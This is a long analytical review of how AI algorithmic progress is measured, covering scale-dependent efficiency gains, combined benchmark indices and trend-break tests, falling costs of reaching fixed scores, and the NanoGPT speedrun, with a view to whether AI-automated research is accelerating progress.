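Measured efficiency grows 4.5x in each of the first two periods and 9x in the third, so the yearly factor rises from 2.1x to 3x and the halving time falls from 11 months to less than 8. The slope ratio is about 1.5, and the faster rate lasts as long as runs keep growing at the new pace, so the speedup would pass a test designed to distinguish a trend break from a one-off jump. But the pace of discovery never changed, and comparing the methods at a constant scale would have shown a steady 1.5x a year.

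The same effect can hide a real speed-up. If the company stopped enlarging its runs after year 4, measured progress would fall from 2.1x to 1.5x a year. But if AI assistance also raised the rate of new discoveries from 1.5x to 2.1x a year, nearly doubling the pace, measured progress would stay at 2.1x.

This makes the historical record hard to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues note that the computation used for the largest training runs grew about 4.2x a year, so a steady rise in measured efficiency could reflect that growth more than a steady supply of new ideas. Statistical models that use the date as a proxy for better methods cannot easily separate the two, because computation also grew steadily over time.

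### Better data counted as better algorithms

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually also include gains from better training data. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. At Epoch AI's best guess of 10x a year, the newer model's methods should be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain such a gain. Part of the gain may come from developers replacing largely unfiltered web pages with carefully selected text, some of it written by other AI models. Data may not explain everything, though. Epoch AI also notes that some studies found very fast progress even after trying to exclude distilled models, which are trained on the output of other models.

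The 2026 paper *pretraining progress is mostly data* measured the contributions of training data and model-building recipes separately. It combined seven public recipes with seven public collections of training text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. It compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different texts. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the compute-equivalent gain from the oldest to the newest was 12x for data and 3.7x for recipes.

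Using the newest recipe and the newest data together improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years, compared with the 44x that multiplying their separate gains would give. Measured in halvings per year, that is less than half the rate of Ho and colleagues' central estimate. But the experiment was small, and its organisers expect some changes to the recipe to help only in larger runs. They also suggest that much of the work on models since 2019 was valuable because it made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure.

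The gain from data probably changes with scale too, but it may shrink. A small model has little capacity, so choosing its training text carefully helps a lot, while a large model can benefit from more text even if the quality is lower. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small scale but became less useful as computation grew, until it was better not to filter. The 12x gain is therefore a poor guide to how much curated web text helps the largest models, although they may benefit from other data, such as material written by paid experts.

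Spending more on data could steepen the efficiency trend without better algorithms or any automation of research. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, a training data supplier, had more than $1 billion in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs. But AI could also be the reason the data improved. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a comment by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in data look like work that automated researchers could do by trial and error. A speed-up from better data would therefore be compatible with a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, but would not be evidence for it unless the company disclosed who or what improved the data.

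### What the headline figures contain

Steven Byrnes tries to separate these contributions in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He sorts improvements in language models since about 2018 into five kinds:

| Kind of improvement | Examples | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| The learning algorithm itself | Mixture of experts, better optimisers | Probably under 10x, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla |
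| Longer inputs | Ways of saving memory on long texts | Important, but no figure |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | FlashAttention, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 20x over a crude first version, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written material, distillation | Important, but no figure |
| New kinds of capability | Reasoning, image input, use of tools | Does not fit an efficiency measure |

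Byrnes's limit of 10x for the learning algorithm works out at about 30% a year, far below the headline rates. He attributes most of the 8-month halving time to scale dependence, relying on Gundlach and colleagues' results. He also doubts Amodei's estimate of 4x a year, which would compound to about 16,000x over seven years. Byrnes thinks Amodei's view implies at least 3,000x even if the rate was lower in the past.

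He attributes some of these gains to counting the same progress twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed in a training run. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Engineers then restore it to 60%. The company might record a 1.5x algorithmic gain, but an outsider comparing one year with the next would find only that it had more chips. Multiplying the 1.5x by the growth in chips would overstate the total gain.

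As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He divides the 600-fold reduction into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from optimisation and 8x from data. He guessed these factors to fit the known total, and says he has no experience training language models. But the later experiment with yearly recipes and datasets also found that data contributed more than model design.

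The five kinds of improvement in Byrnes's breakdown respond to different causes, so the headline rate of progress can speed up because of only one of them. For example, AI systems that write fast, hardware-specific code could raise it through a burst of optimisation gains. If Byrnes is right that these gains have a ceiling, the higher rate would last only until the code was close to the hardware's limits.

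### Whether frequent measurement removes the problem

Scale dependence also affects forecasts of whether AI could keep improving itself with a fixed supply of chips, because gains that came from larger runs would not recur. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but argues the distortion is probably small in the figures AI companies use internally. He expects companies to compare each new set of methods with a recent one every few months, at similar scales.

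He illustrates the calculation with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. It calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, a gain of about 3.3x. This figure includes some benefit from the larger run. To remove it, the company would train a model with the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant scale is 2.5x.

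The same method can be used to estimate how much difference frequent comparisons make. Suppose a company's runs triple in size each year, and it adopts a technique whose advantage grows as steeply as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. A comparison after a year would overstate the technique's gain by about 1.5x, and one after three months by only about 1.1x. Once the technique is part of both the old and new recipes, later growth in its advantage no longer counts as progress. Companies that compare recipes frequently would avoid most of the inflation in a comparison with 2017 LSTMs.

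However, Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress. He bases part of his argument on rumours of gains of 10x a year, and companies may use different methods. His reply also does not help with the public estimates from historical models, which cover many years and cannot be recalculated at constant scale without training models again with both the old and new methods.

Frequent comparisons also don't show whether larger compute budgets help researchers discover methods. Forethought argues that a scale-dependent method becomes easier to notice as experiments grow, because its advantage over a well-tuned older method becomes clearer. A company that suddenly enlarged its experiments might then find more improvements each quarter, each of which would be a real gain even at constant scale. Measured progress would speed up because of the additional chips, without AI systems contributing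 to the research.

Davidson asks companies to publish the data needed for the constant-scale calculation. The calculation requires results for each year's methods at the previous year's scale, along with the scaling curve of the older methods. Forethought makes a similar case for disclosure in its podcast episode with him, *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). Several years of such results would show whether the constant-scale gain was rising or the apparent acceleration came from larger runs.

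## Trends in combined benchmark scores

Experiments with small models help explain where past gains came from, but they can't show whether the strongest models are improving faster now than two years ago. Benchmark scores are more useful for this because developers and outside testers publish them for nearly every major release. But weak models all score near zero on a hard test and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one, so tracking progress over several years requires combining many tests.

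### One scale for models and tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Anson Ho also led the 2024 study of language models. His co-authors this time worked at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that these determine the model's score:

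score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and α determines how sharply scores rise around that point.

The researchers searched for the values of C, D and α that best reproduced 1,324 published scores, about a fifth of what they would have had if every model had taken every test. If one model took only an easy test and another only a hard one, they can still be compared through a third model that took both. To fix the scale, the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, to 0 and its slope to 1. OpenAI's GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and its successor GPT-5 at 2.65. The formula predicts that they would score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, and 3% and 65% on a hypothetical harder test with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4.

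Capability rose in a roughly straight line over time. The fit did not use release dates or training computation, so it did not force this trend. Among models that set a new record, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The median slope was 0.54 across 100 repeat fits with random benchmarks left out.

Epoch AI uses the same approach for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but with different units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one unit is about 24 ECI points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

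A combined score hides differences between skills. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index when it came out in 2026, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that its lead came from mathematics. It scored 170 on the mathematics benchmarks and 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Software engineering is closer than mathematics to the daily work of AI research, so a lead that comes from mathematics is weaker evidence of a model's ability to do that work.

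High scores also don't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Developers may also train for well-known tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared benchmarks that the leading companies report with ones they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, which is less than three months of progress and not statistically significant.

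### Separating software from computation

A model's index score can rise because its developer used more computation or because it used better methods. To separate the two, Ho, Denain and colleagues used a second formula:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is the training computation, k is how much capability extra computation adds, and b is the quality of the methods. A model with a higher b reaches the same capability with less computation.

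They estimated k from three families of models that Meta trained at several sizes: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Models in the same family share their algorithms and data, so differences in their capability should come from computation. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times more computation adds about 0.39 units of capability. They then subtracted k × ln(F) from the capability of each record-setting model to get b, which rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing by k converts this rise into computation, giving a yearly factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x. At that rate, the computation needed to reach a given capability halves every four to five months.

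Total capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with methods accounting for a little over half and computation for the remaining 0.25. According to the formula, training computation would have to grow about 4.5x a year to add 0.25 units, which is roughly consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of about 4.2x a year for the largest training runs.

The uncertainty is large, and most of it comes from k:

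| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain, most capable models | Yearly gain, models with the best methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5x (2x–10x) | 8x (6x–10x) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4x (1x–10x) | 4x (3x–6x) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x (7x–50x) | 30x (20x–40x) |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6x (1x–50x) | 9x (3x–40x) |
| All models with known computation | 0.22 | 2.7x (1.1x–6.5x) | 3.5x (2.6x–4.8x) |

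The brackets in the average row show the spread across the three families, and the other brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The last column follows the models with the highest b at each point in time, even if larger models were more capable.

A small error in k matters because k affects the result twice. With a low k, computation explains less of the rise in capability, so methods must explain more. A low k also means that each unit of capability corresponds to more computation. The researchers were suspicious of the high LLaMA 3.1 figure, but had no strong reason to exclude it. Using all models instead probably makes k too high. Newer models tend to have both more computation and better methods, so fitting a line through all of them counts some of the gains from methods as gains from computation.

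Two cruder checks gave higher rates. A regression that estimated the effects of computation and time together gave 20x a year. A direct comparison of earlier models with later ones that matched them using less computation gave 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. The direct comparison is fragile because a short interval between releases can produce an absurd yearly rate. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation, which would work out at 5¹² times a year.

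The central estimate of 6x a year is about twice the 2024 study's 2.8x, but this doesn't show that software progress sped up. The interval around the new estimate easily includes 2.8x. Benchmark scores also reflect the extra training that turns a text predictor into a reasoning model, which the 2024 study left out.

All these estimates also assume that better methods raise capability by the same amount in small and large training runs. An innovation that helps more in larger runs, such as the transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, would raise k as well as b. Ho, Denain and colleagues didn't have enough frontier models of different sizes to test this assumption.

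### How soon the index would reveal a speed-up

Ho, Denain and colleagues also tested how quickly their method could detect faster progress. They simulated benchmark scores with capability rising at a constant rate until a chosen date, then two, four or eight times faster. They fitted a line with one bend to the record-setting models and counted an acceleration if the ratio of the slopes exceeded a threshold. With moderate noise in the scores, they detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months if it applied to all models.

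Larger accelerations were only slightly quicker to detect, but raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. In the real data, record-setting models appear only about every seven weeks, so two or three months may include just one or two.

The method also raised many false alarms. When the researchers generated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If an analyst thought there was a 10% chance that progress had recently doubled in speed, a detection would raise that chance only to about 23%, even if the method never missed a real doubling. The researchers recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

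### The break of 2024

Ho, Denain and colleagues applied the method to real scores and found a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before the break and 0.69 after it, a ratio of 1.95, just short of the twofold threshold they had set.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes a more detailed test on the ECI, using 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. The best-fitting line with one bend rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that, a ratio of 1.85 (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.1). The date of the bend is less certain than the change itself, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

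A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both. It also scored better in 90% of random resamples of the data on one measure and about 80% on the other. Epoch AI did not test a smooth curve that bends upwards throughout, so the comparison couldn't distinguish a sudden break from a gradual acceleration.

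That comparison came in April 2026 with *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, in which Epoch AI used four measures of capability:

- the ECI
- METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time (on a logarithmic scale)
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code

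Epoch AI tried eight formulas for each measure: a straight line, a line with a possible bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that steepen over time. The steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date and is the kind of curve a runaway feedback loop could produce.

To compare the formulas, Epoch AI fitted each one to the earliest data and predicted the results of the next six months. It measured the error, added one more observation and repeated the process. A formula that only fits past data does badly in this test. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, one of which prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four.

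Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The difference between separate lines and a steepening curve matters for detecting automated research, because a new training technique could raise the rate of progress once, whereas a feedback loop should keep raising it.

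Later data suggest a single rise in the rate of progress. Epoch AI analysed the ECI as it stood on 1 September 2026 and found that the highest score among reasoning models had risen linearly since September 2024, at 14 points a year. The rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year.

| Series | Before | After | Slope ratio | Date of break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Rosetta Stone scale, from 2023 | 0.35 units/year | 0.69 units/year | 1.95 | April 2024 |
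| ECI, December 2021 to December 2025 | 8.3 points/year | 15.5 points/year | 1.85 | April 2024 |
| ECI, data to September 2026 | 6 points/year (non-reasoning) | 14 points/year (reasoning) | about 2.2 | First reasoning models, September 2024 |

The analyses share most of their underlying benchmark scores, so their agreement is less impressive than three independent results would be.

A doubling in the index's slope can reflect a much larger increase in software progress. If growth in training computation added 0.25 units a year both before and after April 2024, methods would have added about 0.10 units a year before the break and 0.44 after it, more than four times as much. With k at 0.168, the yearly gain in efficiency would have risen from 1.8x to about 13x. These estimates depend on the assumed growth in computation.

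Some of that apparent software gain comes from extra computation. Reasoning models use more computation when they answer a question, but the formula counts only the computation used in training. GPT-5's score, for example, is for a setting that allows a lot of reasoning.

### Reasoning models as the cause

Reasoning models are the most likely cause of the break. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and works best where a computer can check them. The acceleration is clearest in mathematics and programming, where such checks are easy. On WeirdML, a single straight line with no break fitted the scores best. Epoch AI suggests that recent training did not focus on the benchmark's restrictive format, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models,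 so the analysis could have missed a break.

The estimated date of the break seems too early for this explanation. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated break and just outside its 90% interval. The mismatch may come from forcing the two halves of the fitted line to meet. On the September 2026 data, the line for reasoning models starts almost 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. The two lines cross in February 2024 if extended backwards. A fit that allows a bend but no jump would therefore tend to put the bend several months too early.

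The record score among non-reasoning models barely moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5), then rose 11 points over the next year, to 137.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. That is close to the pace of the reasoning models, so something besides reasoning may also have sped up progress in 2024. Part of the difference between the two periods could be noise, since the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130.

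The "reasoning model" label can't settle the question. Epoch AI applies it to every model after GPT-4.5, so from March 2025 the label depends only on release date. Epoch AI also notes that more computation when answering, heavier reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other.

Automated AI research is a much less likely cause. In the METR results that Epoch AI used as a comparison, GPT-4 Turbo, released in April 2024, had a time horizon of about seven minutes, and the first reasoning model reached 22 minutes that September. Models that fail half the time on tasks of that length could help a researcher write code, but they could hardly have doubled the speed of the whole field. The 2024 break is therefore a useful precedent, in which a new training method roughly doubled the rate of progress for about two years without AI taking over the research.

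### The trend to November 2026

Claims of a further acceleration have to be compared with the faster trend, since almost any recent model is far above the pre-2024 line. In spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Ben Todd raised the question in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He noted that on Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in only two. But converting the result to the public ECI gave a score of about 161, close to the trend.

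Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large increase in training computation that the company couldn't repeat. He doubted that AI assistance was responsible. He reckoned that if AI had made researchers 1.6 times as productive, as one outside estimate suggested, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

The public index showed no steeper trend over the next few months. GPT-5.5 Pro in April (161.7) and Claude Fable 5 in June (162.5) both set records within 2 points of the trend line. Fable 5 still held the record at the start of September, when the line had reached 165.

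Progress then picked up. GPT-6 Astra took the record with 169, and on 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that AI's contributions to research could accelerate progress, but that the score is "just one data point".

Epoch AI's trend line, fitted before either model came out, gives about 168 for that date. Its 90% prediction interval for the next record runs from about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is at the upper edge of that interval, 6 points above the line and about five months ahead of the trend.

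The record rose at about 27 points a year between June and November, nearly twice the trend. However, a rate based on two chosen models can be misleading. The record rose 6 points in the three months between o1-mini and o1 in late 2024, then only 2 in the next three and a half months. A model's score can also change. Astra had 166 points in Lee's analysis and 169 by November, and Bogaart and colleagues report that a new scoring method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. A 3-point drop would put Fable 5.2's score well inside the interval.

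Extra computation could also explain the whole gap. Six ECI points are about 0.25 units on the original scale. With k at 0.168, a training run about 4.5 times larger than the trend implies would produce that gain with no improvement in methods. Estimates from the three Meta families range from about 3.5 to 8 times. Attributing the gap to better methods would require knowing how much computation Anthropic used.

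Fable 5.2 is therefore a single data point above the trend so far, not evidence of a new slope. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra joined it at the top of the index later in November. A similar score from a second company makes measurement error less likely, but two models released in the same month are little evidence of how fast the next ones will improve.

Later records should be more informative. If Fable 5.2 just arrived early and the old trend resumes, the record should be around 175 in May 2027, barely higher than it is now. If the jump is permanent but the rate stays at 14 points a year, the record should be around 181. If the rate has doubled for good, it should be about 188.

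## The falling cost of reaching a fixed score

A benchmark index follows the best model available, however much its developer spent. Measures of catch-up progress track how much less compute or money newer models need to reach a score that some model has already reached. Published rates for the years since 2023 range from under 2x to 60x a year, and the price of reaching some capability levels has fallen even faster. The higher figures measure different things from the 2.8x a year for 2012 to 2023, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean a huge acceleration.

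### Training computation: 60x, 16x or 20x

The 60x figure is for training computation and comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the December 2025 MIRI post. The post combines Epoch AI's estimates of training computation with scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index averaged ten widely used benchmarks. For each score level from 5 to 65, in steps of five, it lists the models that reached that level with less training computation than any earlier model. A line through those models gives the yearly fall in the computation required.

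At eight of the twelve levels with enough models to fit a line, the requirement fell between 6x and 26x a year, but it fell 210x a year at a score of 25 and 30,000x a year at 45. The author gave each level a subjective weight, with none for the highest levels, and averaged the rates on a logarithmic scale. The weighted mean is 57x, rounded to 60x in the title. The median is 16x, or a halving every 2.9 months. Leaving out the level at 45 would lower the weighted mean to about 25x, closing most of the gap with the median.

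The author forecast 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x, which includes the 2.8x rate. The forecast was also based on older, slower estimates.

Two features of the method probably push the estimate up. The dataset has few weak models from before 2023, so GPT-4, which scored 21.5, counts as the first model to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20. Earlier models probably passed the lowest of these levels with far less computation. The method also selects the lowest computation figure at each level, so a model whose computation is underestimated can set the trend. An early version of the analysis gave about 200x a year, which the author later attributed to errors in Epoch AI's figures for a couple of models.

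### The dispute over Llama and Grok

One critic objected that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove the result. Many people in the field believe Meta and xAI used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods. If such a model is the first to reach a score, the next model to reach it looks like a breakthrough even if it only matches what better developers could already do. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about a week later with much less computation.

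The author reran the analysis without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The weighted mean fell from 57x to 44x, and the median stayed at 16x. The results at levels 30, 35 and 40, which neither model affects, ranged from 17x to 26x. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but still thought the change was significant for removing only two models.

The critic objected more broadly that the method's results, which range from 2x to 30,000x, depend too much on choices that shouldn't matter. The author agreed that nobody should trust the exact number, but replied that even the lower results were mostly well above 3x. The critic also expected the method to overstate progress because newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, and because reasoning models do more of their computation when they answer.

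By the end, the author and the critic disagreed little about catch-up progress itself. Both forecasts started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025 that scored 65.9 on Artificial Analysis's index after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. The author predicted that a year later some model would score 65 with 20 times less computation, and the critic predicted about 13 times less. Checking these forecasts requires scores on the old version of the index, because Artificial Analysis has since changed it. In August 2026 the best model scored only 63.1 on the version used in *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, by the neuroscience software company CatalystNeuro.

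### The price of running a model

*The Price of Progress* (2026), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, measures the cost of running finished models. Gundlach also led the experiments with LSTMs and transformers. The paper multiplies the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark by the lowest available price per token. The prices come from archived web pages and cover April 2024 to November 2025. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model with a lower price per token can still cost more per question if it uses more tokens.

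They then fitted a formula that relates the cost of running a benchmark to a model's score and the date, excluding any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one. The cost of a given score fell 5.3x a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science (90% confidence interval 2.4x to 11.5x), and 11.7x a year on competition mathematics (5.3x to 25.9x). On a software engineering test it fell 4.7x a year, but there were so few models that the interval ran from 0.7x, which would mean the cost rose, to 32x.

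Prices can fall because companies accept lower profits. To remove this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that any company can run them. A provider that charges far more than the cost of the chips will lose customers to others offering the same model, so these prices should follow the cost of computation. Prices for open-weight models fell 4.6x a year on the science test and 4.7x on the mathematics test. Any faster fall across all models is a sign of competition or other commercial causes.

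Chips also became cheaper for the same performance, by about 30% a year on the estimate the researchers used. Dividing by the resulting factor of 1.43 leaves a little over 3x a year for algorithms:

| Cause of the yearly fall in cost | Science test | Mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and other commercial causes | 1.2x | 2.5x |
| Cheaper chips | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| Algorithms | 3.2x | 3.3x |
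| Total | 5.3x | 11.7x |

The algorithmic part is the most stable across the two tests, but it is whatever remains after the other factors are removed, so it includes better data, distillation, more efficient software for running models and any change in the profits of open-weight providers. The 90% interval on the science test runs from 1.5x to 6.8x. The result also depends on leaving out uncompetitive models. With every open-weight model included, the cost of a given science score, adjusted for cheaper chips, rose slightly.

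### Thirteen-fold a year

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a higher estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen 13x a year, or about 47% a quarter. They tracked the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. The rate was 7x to 10x a year for game-based puzzles and 16x to 19x for mathematics.

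The cost of reaching a score fell about 75x a year just after a model first reached it, but only 4.7x a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. In their most striking example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in just under 18 months, or about 80x a year, six times their average. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern, with costs falling 31x a year for the highest band of science scores and 1.7x for the lowest.

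The 13x is a fall in the price users pay, so it includes the effects of cheaper chips and thinner profits. A reader, Nils Lehr, pointed out in a comment on the article that AI companies also subsidise prices with investors' money. If chips and competition contributed as much as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, software would account for about 4x to 8x a year. This range is rough because the two studies covered different periods and mostly different benchmarks.

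### Training costs and running costs

A newer model can take less computation to train but cost more to run. The MIRI post compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen2.5-72B, which was released about seven and a half months earlier. The newer model beat the older one with one-eleventh of the training computation, a reduction of about 46x a year. But it generated about seven times as many tokens to answer the index's questions, and the post estimates that running the index on it cost about $38, about 11 times the $3.40 for the older model.

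Reasoning models make this trade on a large scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models rose 3x to 18x a year while the cost of reaching any fixed score fell.

Both costs matter to the feedback loop, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats running costs as the relevant measure because they determine how many automated researchers a company can run. Its main estimate is the 3.2x from the science test, but that figure rests on few models and a short period, so Tadepalli pools it with three training-based estimates. The pooled rate is 2.5x a year, with a range from 1.5x to 7.5x.

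### Why 3x, 13x and 60x are not a trend

The estimates differ in what they count and which models they follow, and most of them cover overlapping years.

| Source | What fell | Period | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Computation to train a language model to the same loss | 2012–2023 | 2.8x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running cost of the same score, open-weight models, after removing cheaper chips | 2024–2025 | about 3x |
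| Gundlach and colleagues | Running cost of the same score, all models | 2024–2025 | 5x to 12x |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost of the same score | Since 2023 | 13x |
| MIRI post | Lowest training computation for the same score | 2023–2025 | 16x or 57x |

The table's estimates of software progress for periods that include 2024 and 2025 run from about 3x to 57x a year, so the choice of measure can account for the whole range. If progress had sped up from 3x to 60x a year, a study of those years should not find 3x.

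The oldest and newest estimates also differ because they count different gains. The MIRI analysis includes gains from training after the main stage, which Ho and colleagues left out, and from distillation from stronger models. Its author argues that distillation belongs in a measure of catch-up progress because developers will normally use existing models to build new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate of 6x.

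Even a single measure can make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't. Suppose an analyst tracks some scores that models first reached recently, whose costs fall 75x a year, and some first reached two years ago, whose costs fall 4.7x a year. If the two groups are the same size, the geometric mean is about 19x a year. If three-quarters of the scores are recent, perhaps because the analyst has added new benchmarks, it is about 38x. The mean has doubled, even though no score is getting cheaper faster than earlier scores did at the same age.

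### What a comparison over time would need

A valid comparison would apply the same measure to an early and a late period, and follow scores for the same length of time after models first reached them. For example, it could follow scores first reached in 2023 and scores first reached in 2025, each for its first twelve months. It would have to use the same benchmarks or link them carefully, and count the number of tokens models use as well as the price per token. It would also have to remove the effects of chips and profits on prices separately in each period, because a price war in the later period would otherwise look like faster software progress.

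Detecting a speed-up would also take more data than these studies have. On the science test, the interval for the algorithmic part of the fall runs from 0.6 to 2.8 halvings a year. If two successive periods each had that much uncertainty, their rates would have to differ by about 1.5 halvings a year for the difference to be detectable. If the earlier rate were 3.2x a year, the later one would have to be about 9x, which is nearly twice as many halvings a year.

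No one has made this comparison with these cost series. Gundlach and colleagues fitted one rate to their 20 months of data. They suggest that earlier studies found faster falls partly because those studies included the first years of the market, which would point to a slowdown, if anything. Roodman and Bye also give one overall rate, and say that coarser evidence suggests a similar pace back to November 2021. The MIRI author came closest, by repeating the analysis with only models from July 2024 onwards. The median fall was 17x and the weighted mean 71x, compared with 16x and 57x for the whole period. But the whole period includes those same later models, and the difference between the two means is small compared with the spread between score levels.

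Two price series besides Roodman and Bye's extend to 2026, and they conflict. CatalystNeuro claims that the fall in prices is accelerating. Its example is a capability level that cost $1.22 per task in February 2026 and 2.2 cents in August. That 56-fold fall is equivalent to about 3,000x a year, far above the usual pace of about 100x a year given in the same article.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds an index of list prices per token that adjusts for the capability of all the models on sale, not just the cheapest. The index fell about 1.7x a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when important new models were released, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. Because the drops were so concentrated, moving the boundary between an early and a late period by a month could create or remove an apparent acceleration.

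## Public optimisation contests as a test for acceleration

Prices and benchmark scores can change without any improvement in methods. Public optimisation contests rule out most of the other causes. An organiser fixes the task, the target and the hardware, and competitors look for the fastest way to reach the target. Nobody can win by buying more chips or accepting lower profits. A fixed target also prevents training runs from growing ever larger, which distorts long-run estimates. Competitors publish their code, so anyone with the same chips can rerun a record.

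### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, which Jordan (2024) set up in *Modded-NanoGPT*, is the contest closest to the work of the leading AI companies. Competitors train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on unseen web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest run holds the record. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who reached that loss in 45 minutes in May 2024 when he reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

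Competitors may not change the text used for training and testing, and they must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target. They also may not use certain compiler settings that save a few seconds of training but can add half an hour of untimed preparation. Almost everything else is allowed. Jordan added the compiler rule in early 2025 and began timing ten training steps that had previously been excluded. The standing record rose from 2.93 to 3.00 minutes with no change in the algorithm.

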